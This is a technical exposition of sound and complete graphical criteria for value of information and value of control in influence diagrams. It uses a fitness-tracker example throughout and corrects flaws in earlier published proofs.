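The second addition is a node for the tracker's designer, with an arrow to firmware, in a graph where the system observes the firmware version. Suppose the designer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and that a skilled designer produces the new firmware and an unskilled one produces the old. The system's best expected utility is 0.95. Observing the designer has no value, because the designer affects the reading only through the firmware, which the system already observes. But the path designer → firmware → step count → D → fitness remains in the minimal reduction. Making the designer skilled raises expected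 utility to 1, so the value of control is 0.05.

The weather is also worth controlling but not observing if the person's mood counts as utility, as in the earlier example. Making every day sunny would raise expected mood from 0.5 to 1, so controlling the weather is worth 0.5.

The criterion for control also covers variables that D affects, which the decision-maker could not observe before choosing. Suppose D is a recommendation, and the person eats the recommended amount with probability 0.75 and the other amount otherwise. Actual intake lies on the path from D to fitness, and the best expected utility is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. If the person always followed the recommendation, expected utility would be 0.9, so controlling actual intake is worth 0.2. The new rule for intake may depend on the recommendation but not on activity, so it cannot correct the system's mistakes.

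### Variables without parents

For a hidden variable with no parents, control is always worth at least as much as observation. Suppose the decision-maker could see X and followed the best policy for that situation. Write V(x) for its expected utility when X has the value x. Its overall expected utility is the average

Σ P(x) V(x),

where the sum is over the possible values of X. At least one value, x*, must have a V(x*) no lower than this average. A decision-maker with control can fix X at x* and follow the part of the policy meant for that value. It doesn't need to see X, since it has chosen the value itself.

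This argument works because X has no parents, so learning that X is x* and setting X to x* lead to the same probabilities for everything else. The decision-maker with control therefore gets V(x*). Observing X gives it the average of V(x) over the values of X, while controlling X lets it pick the best value. In the original tracker model, observing activity and controlling it are each worth 0.1, because the system can be right every time at either value. If being active added 0.5 to fitness, observing activity would still be worth 0.1, but controlling it would be worth 0.35.

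The variable has to be hidden, because otherwise the two values are measured from different baselines. If the system already observed activity, it would lose 0.1 without that link but gain nothing from control, because it would already be right every time.

The argument also fails for variables with parents, because learning such a variable's value provides information about its causes, while setting it does not. Someone who sees dirty gym clothes should assign probability 0.95 to activity, but someone who has made the clothes dirty should leave it at 0.5. In Shachter and Heckerman's example, choosing to pay no income tax would leave a person with more money, but learning that one will pay none is probably bad news, since it may mean that one has lost one's job.

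### Why the arrows have to be causal

The same distinction explains why reversing an arrow in the tracker model gave the wrong value of control. The appendix to the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues has an example small enough to check by hand. The variables Y and X and the decision D are each 0 or 1. Y is 1 with probability 0.5, X copies Y, and utility is X + D. Y could be a light switch, for instance, and X the lamp it controls.

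The causal diagram has the arrows Y → X → utility and D → utility. The best decision is always 1, so the best expected utility is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Turning the switch on guarantees that the lamp is on, which raises utility to 2. Controlling the switch is therefore worth 0.5.

A second diagram reverses the arrow between the switch and the lamp. The lamp is now on with probability 0.5, and the switch copies the lamp. Under every policy, the joint probabilities are the same as in the first diagram, and the best expected utility is still 1.5. But the switch no longer has a directed path to utility, so the criterion rules out value of control, and a calculation also gives zero. Someone who relied on this diagram would see no reason to accept a free chance to turn on the lamp with the switch. Observing the switch is worth nothing in either diagram, because the best decision is 1 whatever the switch's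 position.

The appendix also has a pair of diagrams in which X copies D. Utility is again X + D in the causal diagram, and Everitt and colleagues state that X has positive value of control, but whether it does depends on the values X can take. If X can only be 0 or 1, choosing D = 1 already gives the maximum utility of 2, so control adds nothing. If X could also be 2, controlling X would raise utility to 3. The causal diagram correctly admits value of control for X, though not every model with that diagram has it.

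Both diagrams of the switch and lamp are causal in Shachter and Heckerman's weaker sense, because D affects neither variable. Their method can still avoid the error, since it represents control of the switch as an additional decision with an arrow to the switch. That decision would affect the lamp, so their definition requires a directed path from the added decision to the lamp. The reversed diagram has no such path and therefore does not meet the definition. The error arises only if one checks the diagram against the original decision and then uses it to value control over a different variable.

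## Soundness: why a negative verdict holds in every model

If the criterion for value of information is sound, a variable that it rules out has no value in any model with the same graph. Because a graph has infinitely many models, the proof relies on d-separation, which guarantees independence in all of them. It then shows that an optimal decision-maker gains nothing from observing a variable that is independent of downstream utility given the decision and the other observations.

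### Removing one link

Suppose the decision-maker observes X, and write R for its other observations. Suppose also that X is nonrequisite, so that X ⊥ U_D | {D} ∪ R. In any model with this graph, X then tells us nothing about the downstream utilities once D and R are known. For every decision d, and all values r and x that can occur together,

E[downstream utility | d, r, x] = E[downstream utility | d, r].

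Call the right-hand side Q(d, r). There are finitely many decisions, so for each r some decision maximizes Q(d, r). Because x does not appear in Q, that decision is best whatever the value of X. Picking one such decision for each r gives a policy that ignores X and does at least as well in every situation as any policy that uses it. This policy is still available after the link X → D is removed, so the decision-maker loses nothing.

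Everitt and colleagues gave a similar short proof in 2019. In the tracker model, X is the distance estimate and R is the step count, and the policy that ignores X copies the count.

The short proof states the equation for the sum of all utility nodes, but the equation can fail for that sum. Suppose again that the wearer's mood adds 1 to utility on sunny days, and that the system sees the weather. The best attainable total is then 1.9 in sunshine and 0.9 in rain, so expected total utility depends on a nonrequisite observation. The observation still doesn't help the system choose, because sunshine adds the same amount whatever the system recommends. The earlier proof by Lauritzen and Nilsson splits the sum into a downstream part, which does not depend on x, and a remainder, which does not depend on d because the observations d-separate D from everything that D cannot affect, so only the downstream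 part can make one decision better than another.

A smaller problem is that Q(d, r), an average over the cases in which the decision-maker chose d after seeing r, is undefined under a policy that never makes that choice. Lauritzen and Nilsson avoid this by calculating with a policy that picks every decision with equal probability. They can do this because the consequences of a decision, given everything the decision-maker saw, do not depend on the policy that produced it.

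For a hidden variable X, the same argument applies to the graph with the link X → D added. If the criterion rules X out, X is nonrequisite in that graph, so some optimal policy ignores X. The decision-maker could have followed that policy without the link.

### Two copies of one signal

This proves that removing any one nonrequisite link does not lower the maximum expected utility, but it does not yet prove the same for removing all of them together. The inference from one to all does not hold in general for observations that merely happen to be worthless in a particular model.

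Suppose the tracker sends its step count by Bluetooth and by Wi-Fi. The system sees both messages, but neither the count itself nor a distance estimate. Both messages always equal the count, so the system can copy either one and get expected utility 0.9. If it loses one message, it copies the other and still gets 0.9. If it loses both, it can only guess, and gets 0.5. Each message therefore has zero value of information given the other, although the pair has a value of information of 0.4.

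In terms of probability, the Bluetooth message A is independent of fitness given D and the Wi-Fi message B, and B is independent of fitness given D and A. But the pair is not independent of fitness given D alone. To go from the first two statements to the third, one would need a rule called the intersection property:

if A ⊥ U | B, C and B ⊥ U | A, C, then {A, B} ⊥ U | C.

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) describes the intersection property as important in statistical modelling but not universally valid. The two messages are a counterexample to it for probabilistic independence.

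The graphical criterion avoids this error because it rules out neither message. The test for A marks D and B. A route runs from fitness back to activity, then forwards through the unmarked step count to A, so A is requisite. By symmetry, so is B, and the minimal reduction keeps both links. The arrows do not show whether the copies are exact. In another model with the same graph, the Wi-Fi message might match the count with probability only 0.8, and losing the Bluetooth message would then lower expected utility from 0.9 to 0.74.

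### Why all nonrequisite links can go together

Unlike probabilistic independence, d-separation always has the intersection property. Lauritzen and Nilsson list it among the rules that Verma and Pearl established for d-separation, with the condition that A and B do not overlap. An appendix to *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) proves the same rules again, and *Unifying Markov Properties for Graphical Models* (2016) extends them to separation in a much wider class of graphs.

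For a single decision, a direct argument handles any number of links at once. Write R for the requisite observations and N for all the nonrequisite ones. The claim is that

N ⊥ U_D | {D} ∪ R.

Suppose some path from a downstream utility to a member of N were open given D and R. Let A be the first member of N on that path, starting from the utility. The part of the path from the utility to A stays open when we also condition on the rest of N. A newly observed variable blocks a path only if it is the middle node of a chain or fork on it, and this part contains no member of N before A. Extra observations also cannot close a collider. So A is d-connected to a downstream utility given D and all the other observations, which makes A requisite. This contradicts the assumption that A is nonrequisite, so no such path exists.

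The same reasoning fails for the two messages if "nonrequisite" is replaced by "independent of fitness in this model". The path fitness ← activity → step count → A does not pass through B, so it stays open in the graph when we condition on B. In the model, however, anyone who knows B also knows the step count and learns nothing more from A. A is independent of fitness given B because the message matches the count exactly, not because an arrow is missing.

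Once the joint d-separation is established, the proof for one link works for the whole set, with N in place of X. Suppose the system sees the step count, the distance estimate and a calorie figure computed from the distance estimate. The last two are nonrequisite, because observing the count blocks the only route to the distance estimate, and observing the distance estimate blocks the only route to the calorie figure. The system can drop both links and still get 0.9 by copying the count. The number of deterministic policies to compare falls from 256 to 4.

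Lauritzen and Nilsson reach the same result by removing links one at a time. They prove that removing one nonrequisite link leaves the others nonrequisite, so removing them in turn never lowers the maximum expected utility. That proof also relies on the intersection property.

For a single decision, requisite links also stay requisite when nonrequisite ones are removed. Suppose removing the link from a nonrequisite observation A blocks the path that made X requisite. That path must then contain a collider that was open only because A was observed. Following the path from the utility to the collider, and then the arrows down to A, gives a route that would make A requisite, unless it met X first, in which case X would still be requisite. One round of tests on the original graph is therefore enough to find the minimal reduction. With several decisions, removing one link can make another nonrequisite,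 so *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* repeats the test until no nonrequisite links remain.

### Adding several observations

In a particular model, two hidden variables can be worthless to observe separately but valuable to observe together. Suppose two hidden, fair coins determine whether the wearer exercises, with activity equal to 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Seeing only one coin doesn't help the system predict activity, so with the step count its expected utility is still 0.9. Seeing both coins reveals activity exactly and raises expected utility to 1.

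Composition, the other rule in Boege's title, is the one that fails for probabilities here: if A and B are each independent of U given C, then so is the pair. It holds for d-separation because any open path to the pair is an open path to one of its members. So if the criterion rules out each of two hidden variables, they are also worthless together. It does not rule out the coins, since each has an open path coin → activity → fitness.

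### An optimal policy that uses only requisite observations

The proof for control relies on the fact that every model with a single decision has an optimal policy that depends only on requisite observations (Lemma 25 in the appendix to Everitt et al., 2021).

The 2019 paper had no such lemma. Its proof for control cited the theorem about one link and concluded that nonrequisite observations "can never affect the optimal decision". Extending the theorem from one nonrequisite link to all of them at once requires the joint argument above. The quoted conclusion is also slightly too strong, because an optimal policy may use a nonrequisite observation to choose between equally good decisions. The proof needs only the weaker claim that some optimal policy uses none of these observations.

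The proof of the lemma starts with an optimal policy π* that may use every observation. It then fixes the nonrequisite observations at a single value n₀ and defines a new policy that, for each r, makes the decision π* would make given r and n₀. The new policy ignores the actual nonrequisite observations. Since these don't affect which decision is best given r, a decision that is best given r and n₀ is also best given r and any other n.

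This works if n₀ can occur alongside every requisite value that can occur. If n₀ can't occur alongside one of those values, r, then π* can choose badly for that combination and still be optimal, because the combination never arises. Copying that choice can then turn an optimal policy into a poor one.

For example, suppose the tracker's distance estimate matches the step count with probability 1 instead of 0.8. The graph is the same, so the estimate is still nonrequisite. Since the two readings always agree, a policy that copies the estimate is now optimal, with expected utility 0.9.

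| Step count | Distance estimate | Probability | Policy that copies the estimate | Fix the estimate at 0 | Fix the estimate at 1 | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate can only be 0 or 1. Whichever value the proof fixes it at, the new policy always recommends that value, and expected utility drops to 0.5.

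The lemma is still true, and the repair is to choose a good decision directly instead of copying one. For each requisite value r that can occur, pick a decision that maximizes

Q(d, r) = E[downstream utility | d, r].

For values of r that never occur, any decision will do. By the joint d-separation, Q(d, r) equals E[downstream utility | d, r, n] for every n that can occur together with r. The chosen decision is therefore best in every situation that can arise, so this policy, which uses only r, is optimal. In the example, Q(1, 1) = 0.9 and Q(0, 1) = 0.1, so the system recommends 1 after a count of 1 and, by the same calculation, 0 after a count of 0.

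Lauritzen and Nilsson's proof for one link already has this form. One could also fix the copying method by choosing, for each r, an n₀ that can occur with it. Maximizing is simpler because it does not need an optimal policy to start from.

### Soundness for control

The criterion for control rules out X if the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to a utility node. In the proof that the value of control is then zero in every model with the graph, g₀ is X's original rule and V(π, g) is the expected utility of policy π when X follows rule g.

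1. Take any soft intervention g on X. The new rule may use only X's parents and independent randomness, so the intervened model has the same graph as the original.
2. Whether an observation is requisite depends only on the graph. The two models therefore have the same requisite observations and the same minimal reduction.
3. By the lemma, the intervened model has an optimal policy π_g that uses only requisite observations. No policy does better than V(π_g, g) while X follows g.
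4. Under π_g, the decision does not depend on any observation whose link the reduction removed, so the minimal reduction contains every dependence that remains. X is neither a utility node nor an ancestor of one in that graph, so restoring its original rule does not change expected utility: V(π_g, g) = V(π_g, g₀).
5. The decision-maker could have followed π_g without controlling X, so V(π_g, g₀) is at most max V(π), the best it can do without control.
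6. No choice of g therefore gives more than max V(π). The value of control cannot be negative, so it is zero.

The fourth line relies on the product formula for the probability of a full outcome. We get the distribution of a utility node by summing that product over all the other variables, starting with those that have no children left in the product. Each such variable's rule sums to 1 and drops out, until only the rules for the utility node and its ancestors remain. X's rule is among those that drop out.

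This line would be false for an arbitrary policy. Suppose the system copies the distance estimate, which in the original model matches the step count with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is then 0.74. A new rule that makes the estimate equal to the count raises this to 0.9, so the intervention helps a system that follows this policy. The intervention does not raise the best attainable expected utility, which was already 0.9 because the system could copy the count.

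The proof takes a policy that is optimal after the intervention (third line) and compares it with the best policy available before (fifth line). It would not be enough to start with a policy that was optimal before the intervention and observe that X has no effect on it, because the intervention might have made another policy better than that one.

The third line also depends on the repair to the lemma. Copying from a fixed value would have worked in the original tracker model, where every combination of step count and estimate can occur. But the proof applies the lemma to the intervened model, and an intervention can make some combinations impossible. For example, setting the estimate equal to the count produces exactly the model in the table, where copying fails. The proof must cover such rules because it has to hold for every soft intervention.

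The first two lines of the proof depend on the restriction to X's own parents. A rule that made the distance estimate respond to activity would add an arrow to the graph and make the estimate requisite, so the proof would fail at the first line.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues divided the proof into two cases. In the first, X has no directed path to a utility node even in the full graph, so Shachter's 1986 condition already rules X out. In the second, which is the only case that needs the lemma, the full graph has such a path but the minimal reduction does not. Every directed path from X to utility in the full graph then goes through a nonrequisite observation followed by D.

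## Completeness: why neither criterion can be sharpened

A sound criterion can still keep a variable that has no value in any model with the graph. To prove that a criterion never does this, one has to find, for each graph and each variable it keeps, a model with that graph in which the variable has positive value. The model's rules can be artificial, as long as each node's rule uses only that node's parents.

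### Dependence is not the same as value

The completeness of d-separation is not enough to prove that neither criterion can be sharpened. That result, which Geiger and Pearl proved in 1990, guarantees that d-connected variables are dependent in at least one model, but a decision-maker cares about expected utility. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that two variables can be dependent without either changing the other's average, and added in 2021 that the best attainable utility might not change either.

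Three small models with the arrows X → D, X → U and D → U show the difference. X is a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and D is also 0 or 1.

| Model | Utility if X = 0 | Utility if X = 1 | Expected utility of decision d, given X | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | D | D − 1 or D + 1, equally likely | d | always 1 |
| Bonus | D | D + 1 | d + X | always 1 |
| Match | 1 if D = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if D = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if d = X, otherwise 0 | equal to X |

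In the risk model, X reveals how uncertain the utility is, so the two are dependent, but expected utility is the same for both values of X. In the bonus model, X changes expected utility by the same amount for both decisions, so the decision-maker chooses 1 whatever the value of X. Observing X has value only in the match model, where it raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

The exact condition for positive value of information is stricter than requiring either kind of change. Let r be the values of the other observations and Q(d, r, x) the expected utility of decision d given everything observed. X has positive value of information if and only if, for some r that can occur, no single decision maximizes Q(d, r, x) for every x that can occur with r. If one decision were best for every such x, the decision-maker could choose it without observing X.

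The gap in the risk model is easy to close. If U depends on X, then the probability of some value u of the utility node changes with X. If we relabel the utilities so that u is worth 1 and every other value is worth 0, expected utility becomes the probability of u, so it changes with X too. Relabelling is not guaranteed to close the gap in the bonus model, because the theorem about d-separation does not guarantee that the effect of X depends on the decision. Everitt and colleagues therefore built a model from scratch, in which the decision-maker has to match a hidden variable, instead of adapting the proof of that theorem.

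### Where the 1999 proof went wrong

Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove completeness twenty years earlier for "required" variables, those on which the optimal choice depends in some model. Under one of their informal rules, X is required if, in some model, it affects the expected value of a utility function that matters to D. They formalize this as the condition that the probability distribution of the utility function's inputs, given D and everything known before it, is a function of X.

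The translation replaces expected utility with probability, but a variable can change a distribution without changing its mean, as X does in the risk model. If the noise in that model is given its own node N, the utility is D + N. N is always 0 when X = 0, and is −1 or 1 when X = 1. The distribution of N depends on X, as the formula requires, but its mean is 0 in both cases. Everitt and colleagues identified this error in a footnote to their 2021 paper.

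The informal rule also fails to account for the bonus model, where X affects expected utility and the utility function matters to D, but the optimal choice never depends on X. X is still required in this graph because the match model has the same arrows, but the informal argument doesn't establish this.

For the direction at issue, Nielsen and Jensen's proof of their theorem is a single sentence, in which they call the result apparent from the preceding examples. Some of these examples come close to what a proof needs. In one, a variable B has two causes, A and C. B reveals C when it agrees with A and gives no information about C otherwise, so knowing A helps the decision-maker interpret B. But the examples are particular diagrams, and Nielsen and Jensen extend them to arbitrary graphs only in words. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues counted Nielsen and Jensen among the few who had established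 a completeness result. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues described that argument as an attempted proof and their own as the first correct one.

### Hiding one sign behind another

The construction uses variables, called signs here, that take the values 1 and −1. A sign multiplied by itself is always 1. A random sign is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Multiplying a sign by an independent random sign hides the original completely, since the product is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the original was.

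In the tracker graph, the step count is d-connected to fitness by the path step count ← activity → fitness. Let activity be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the step count copy it, and let fitness be activity × D, where D is 1 or −1. Let the distance estimate always be 0, so that it gives no information about activity. A system that sets D equal to the step count always gets fitness 1. Without the step count, it sees only a constant, so every policy has expected utility 0. The step count is therefore worth 1.

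Firmware is harder, because its path to fitness contains a collider: firmware → step count ← activity → fitness. Write X for firmware, O for the step count, S for activity and U for fitness. Let X and S be independent random signs, and let

O = X·S and U = S·D.

The four combinations of X and S are equally likely.

| X | S | O = X·S | Decision X·O | U if D = X·O | U if D = O | U if D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
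| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | | | **1** | **0** | **0** |

If the system sees both X and O, it can choose D = X·O = X·X·S = S and get utility 1 every time. If it sees only O, it has four deterministic policies. Two of them, copying O and always choosing 1, appear in the table and average 0. The other two, reversing O and always choosing −1, flip the sign of every entry in those columns, so they also average 0. Randomizing among the four therefore averages 0 too. When O = 1, the top and bottom rows are both possible, and S is 1 in one and −1 in the other.

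This is the earlier model of accurate and reversing trackers in different notation. Firmware is worth 1 here, rather than 0.5, because a wrong recommendation scores −1 instead of 0.

Completeness is a claim about one variable at a time. In the model in the table, the step count has no value as long as the system can't see the firmware version, because the system gets 0 with or without the count. Showing that the step count can have value takes a different model, such as the one in which it copied activity.

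### The general construction

Now take any graph with a single decision and any X that the criterion for value of information keeps. X is then d-connected to some utility node U downstream of D, given D and the other observations. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* names three kinds of path that must exist in this case:

- a control path, which is a directed path from D to U;
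- an information path, which runs from X to U and is open given D and the other observations;
- an observation path from each collider on the information path, which is a directed path to something the decision-maker sees.

The control path exists because U is downstream of D. The observation paths exist because a collider is open only if it, or something it affects, is D or an observation other than X, and arrows can reach D only through an observation. If the arrows from a collider reach D only through X, the collider is unnecessary, because the information path from U to the collider can continue along the arrows from there to X.

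An information path has the form

X ← S₀ → C₁ ← S₁ → C₂ ← … → Cₘ ← Sₘ → U,

where each arrow may stand for several arrows in a row, all pointing the same way. The S's are its sources and the C's its colliders. X may itself be the first source, as firmware was, and there may be no colliders, as with the step count. The decision-maker sees none of the sources, except S₀ when it is X. The rules are as follows:

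1. Each source is an independent random sign.
2. Each collider is the product of its two neighbours on the information path.
3. U is the product of its neighbour on the control path and its neighbour on the information path.
4. Any other node on one of these paths copies the node before it.
5. Every node off the paths is always 0, including the other utility nodes.

Write Oᵢ for the observation at the end of the path from collider Cᵢ. Then X = S₀, Oᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁·Sᵢ and U = Sₘ·D, so D should match the last source. A decision-maker who sees X can multiply everything it has been given:

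X·O₁·O₂·…·Oₘ = S₀·(S₀·S₁)·(S₁·S₂)·…·(Sₘ₋₁·Sₘ) = Sₘ.

Every source except the last appears twice and cancels. Choosing D equal to this product gives utility 1 with certainty.

Without X, reverse the sign of every source at once. Each Oᵢ is a product of two sources, so none of the observations changes, but Sₘ does. The original and reversed patterns are equally likely, so whatever the decision-maker sees, Sₘ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Every policy then has expected utility 0, and X is worth exactly 1 however long the path is. With two colliders, for example, these two patterns look the same to a decision-maker who cannot see X:

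| S₀ = X | S₁ | S₂ | O₁ = S₀·S₁ | O₂ = S₁·S₂ | X·O₁·O₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The observations O₁ and O₂ show where the sequence of sources changes sign, but not its starting sign. X supplies the starting sign, and the last column then equals S₂ in both rows.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, describe the same construction with bits instead of signs. A collider takes the exclusive or of its neighbours, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, and the reward is 1 for a correct match and 0 otherwise. The value of X is then 0.5. They also show that the construction can fail with several decisions, because a later decision may make the match on its own.

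### When paths share nodes

The proof so far has treated the paths as separate, but they may cross. A node where two paths cross can have only one rule, but it might need to copy a different variable for each path.

The information path may meet the control path before U. For example, if intake and activity both affect weight, and only weight affects fitness, both paths pass through weight on the way to fitness. In both the 2019 and 2021 proofs, the first shared node computes the product that U would have computed, and the nodes after it copy the result to U. If the paths separate again after meeting, the 2021 proof redirects the information path along the control path. This cannot block the information path, because the shared part is downstream of D and the decision-maker observes nothing there.

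Two colliders may also lead to the same observation. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues let that observation hold a pair of values, one from each collider, so a single node O would hold both S₀·S₁ and S₁·S₂. Any node that the two observation paths share before O must also hold both values. The decision-maker learns the same thing as it would from two separate observations, so the calculation does not change.

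In 2021, Everitt and colleagues changed the path instead. If the observation paths from C₁ and C₂ meet at O, the information path can go from S₀ through C₁ to O, and then back through C₂ to S₂. O becomes the only collider between S₀ and S₂, and S₁ is no longer needed. The rule at O is now S₀·S₂, and D = X·O again equals S₂. Each such change leaves fewer colliders, so the process must end.

The same method works if an observation path runs into the information path itself. We can reroute the information path along the observation path, from the collider to the meeting point. If the meeting point becomes a collider, it is open because it still leads to the observation. Each shortcut either removes a collider or replaces it with one that has a shorter path to its observation, so this process also ends.

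### The route through response incentives

The 2019 proof compares the two expected utilities directly, as above. The 2021 proof is less direct because Everitt and colleagues also wanted a result about response incentives. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, intervening to change the variable would change the decision in some circumstance. They first construct a model with a response incentive on X, and then conclude that an observation to which every optimal policy responds must be material.

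This last step is not valid in general. Suppose the tracker's distance estimate always equals the step count. Every optimal policy responds to the step count, because changing it also changes the estimate, and an optimal system has to follow the two readings when they agree. But the step count is not material in this model, since a system that lost the link could still get 0.9 by copying the estimate, and would still respond to the step count through it.

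The theorem still holds because the constructed model has no such substitute. When X is the observation being assessed, the other observations reveal only where the signs change, and reversing every source shows that no policy can do better than 0 without X. The direct comparison is therefore the safer way to finish the proof.

### Independent proofs

Everitt and colleagues say that two other groups discovered the completeness result for observation independently after the 2019 preprint appeared. They cite a theorem in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) and another in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2020). Lee and Bareinboim mention the preprint in a footnote as a recent use of the same condition for single decisions.

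Lee and Bareinboim's theorem covers any number of decisions, but it characterizes a property slightly different from positive value of information. They call a set of decisions and observations non-redundant if, in some model, there is a policy whose expected reward changes whenever one removes any member of the set and otherwise keeps the policy's behaviour the same on average. The policy need not be optimal. Suppose X is a fair coin, decision 0 pays nothing, and decision 1 pays 1 if X = 0 and 2 if X = 1. A policy that copies X earns 1 on average, while one that chooses 1 half the time without seeing X earns 0.75. Removing X therefore changes the expected reward, but observing X has no value because always choosing 1 earns 1.5, the most any policy can earn.

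For a single decision, the graphical condition is the same under both definitions. Carey and colleagues, who include Lee from the 2020 paper, credit both groups with the criterion for positive value and the construction that proves it.

### Completeness for control

X satisfies the criterion for control if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues introduced this criterion in 2019, so there was no earlier proof to repair. Their proof has two cases, depending on whether the path passes through D.

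If the path avoids D, let X always be 0, let each later node on the path copy the one before it, and let every node off the path be 0. Total utility is then 0 under every policy, and fixing X at 1 raises it to 1. This construction applies to activity in the tracker graph, where fitness can equal activity and ignore the recommendation. It also covers a utility node, whose path to itself has length zero. In the 2019 version, X starts as a fair coin, so the value of control is 0.5 instead of 1.

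Nielsen and Jensen had used the same copying device in 1999 for a different purpose, to show that a decision can affect any utility node it has a directed path to.

If the path passes through D, the decision-maker has to gain from X by way of an observation. Let W be the observation through which the path enters D. Because its link is still in the minimal reduction, W is requisite, so the construction for value of information applies to it. In that construction W equals the first source S and is worth 1. Now make X a switch:

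W = X·S, with X always 0.

W is then always 0 and carries no information about S, so every policy has expected utility 0. Setting X to 1 restores W = S, and the decision-maker can get utility 1. The value of control is therefore 1.

The firmware example illustrates the switch. Activity is a random sign, the step count is firmware × activity, and fitness is activity × D, as in the four-row table. This time the system can't observe the firmware, which is always 0, so the tracker displays 0 every day. Installing version 1 makes the display equal to activity. Version −1 works equally well, because the system can undo a reversal it knows about.

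The switch takes a slightly different form depending on where X lies relative to the path from S to W.

| Position of X | Example in the tracker graph | New rule for X | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a separate path that joins the one from S to W | firmware, with W the step count and S activity | always 1 | W becomes equal to S |
| On the path from S to W, after S | the step count itself | copy the previous node on the path | W becomes equal to S |
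| At S | activity | always 1 | S becomes known |

In each row, X starts at 0, and the best attainable utility rises from 0 to 1. The case in which the path avoids D also covers the example of activity.

The middle row needs a soft intervention that lets the step count vary, because a step count fixed at one value carries no information. The 2019 proof treats this case separately and requires an intervention that restores the information X carries about the source. The 2021 proof gives only the intervention that fixes X at 1, which works for firmware and activity but not for the step count.

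The path from X to W may also cross other parts of the construction. The simplest remedy is to use the 2019 device of letting nodes carry two values. Each node on the path keeps its existing value and also passes on the position of a switch, which X sets. W shows its value only if the switch is on. X starts with the switch off, and its new rule turns the switch on and changes nothing else. The nodes in between can therefore still serve their other functions in the construction, and if the decision-maker observes one of them, the only extra information it gains is the switch position.

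### No room for a sharper test

In a graph with one decision, a test is unsound if it rules out any variable that the corresponding criterion keeps. For every such variable, the general constructions supply a model with exactly the same arrows in which the variable has positive value. For example, the criterion for value of information keeps firmware in the tracker graph, and the four-row table is a model with that graph's arrows in which firmware is worth 1. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe this criterion as unique, meaning that any other sound and complete test must rule out exactly the same variables. The same holds for the criterion for value of control.

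This also means that the minimal reduction cannot be shrunk further using the graph alone. Each information link that remains in it is valuable in some model with the original graph, and deleting that link would lower the decision-maker's utility in that model.

A test can rule out more cases only if it uses information beyond the arrows. For example, if every tracker is known to have the same firmware, observing the version can't help, but controlling it could. In the switch model every tracker has the same firmware, and changing it is worth 1. The constructed models are deliberately extreme, and they show only that value is possible, not that an ordinary model with the same graph is likely to have it.

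## What a verdict from the graph says about a particular model

If either criterion rules out value for a variable, the variable has no value in any model with that graph. When a criterion does not rule out value, the variable may still have none in a particular model. For example, the criterion for value of information does not rule out value for the tracker's firmware, although observing the firmware was worth nothing in the original model. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore presents such criteria as a way to rule out incentives.

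Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2019 that their criteria can overestimate incentives, but suggested that this would be rare. They cited Christopher Meek's theorem that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models, and thought it could likely be adapted to incentives. (They wrote that Meek had already proved the result for incentives, which must be a slip, since his theorem is about dependence.) The adaptation fails for value of information, but it works for value of control if the variable can affect utility by a path that avoids the decision.

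### Why d-connected variables are almost always dependent

In a graph without decisions, where each variable has a fixed number of possible values, a model is determined by the entries in its probability tables. Each model is therefore a point in a space with one dimension for each free entry. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved that the points at which some d-connected variables are independent have a total volume of zero. If the entries are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of getting such a point is therefore zero.

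The proof works because independence is a polynomial equation in the table entries, since every probability in the model is a sum of products of those entries. If the variables are d-connected, at least one model breaks the equation, and the solutions of a polynomial equation that sometimes fails have no volume, just as a curve drawn in a square has no area. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) contains a related result, which doesn't restrict the distributions to tables of a fixed size, that distributions with extra independences never fill even a small region.

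### Worthless observations fill whole regions

Models in which an observation has no value fill regions of the parameter space. Suppose that an intake of 0 in the tracker example is close to starvation. An intake of 1 gives an active person a fitness of 10 and an inactive person 8, while an intake of 0 gives them 1 and 3. The system should recommend 1 to everybody, so it gains nothing from observing activity, even though activity affects fitness at either intake. An intake of 1 is better by 9 for active people and by 5 for inactive people, so the recommendation stays the same if each of the four fitness values changes by less than 2.5, whatever the probability that a person is active.

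X has zero value of information when, for each set of other observations, some decision is at least as good as the alternatives whatever X turns out to be. If that decision is better by a clear margin, it stays better when the model's parameters change slightly, so the value of information stays zero. Any graph with a utility downstream of D has a region of parameter values where this happens, because one can always write a model in which one decision is far better than the rest.

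The firmware example shows how different the two kinds of exception are. Suppose the old and new versions are equally common, activity is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and fitness is again 1 if the intake matches activity and 0 otherwise. Let a be the probability that the step count matches activity under the old version, and b the same probability under the new one. The possible pairs (a, b) form a square.

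| Property of firmware, given the intake and the readings | Where it holds | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of fitness | on the diagonal a = b | none |
| No value of information | a and b both at least 0.5, or both at most 0.5 | half |

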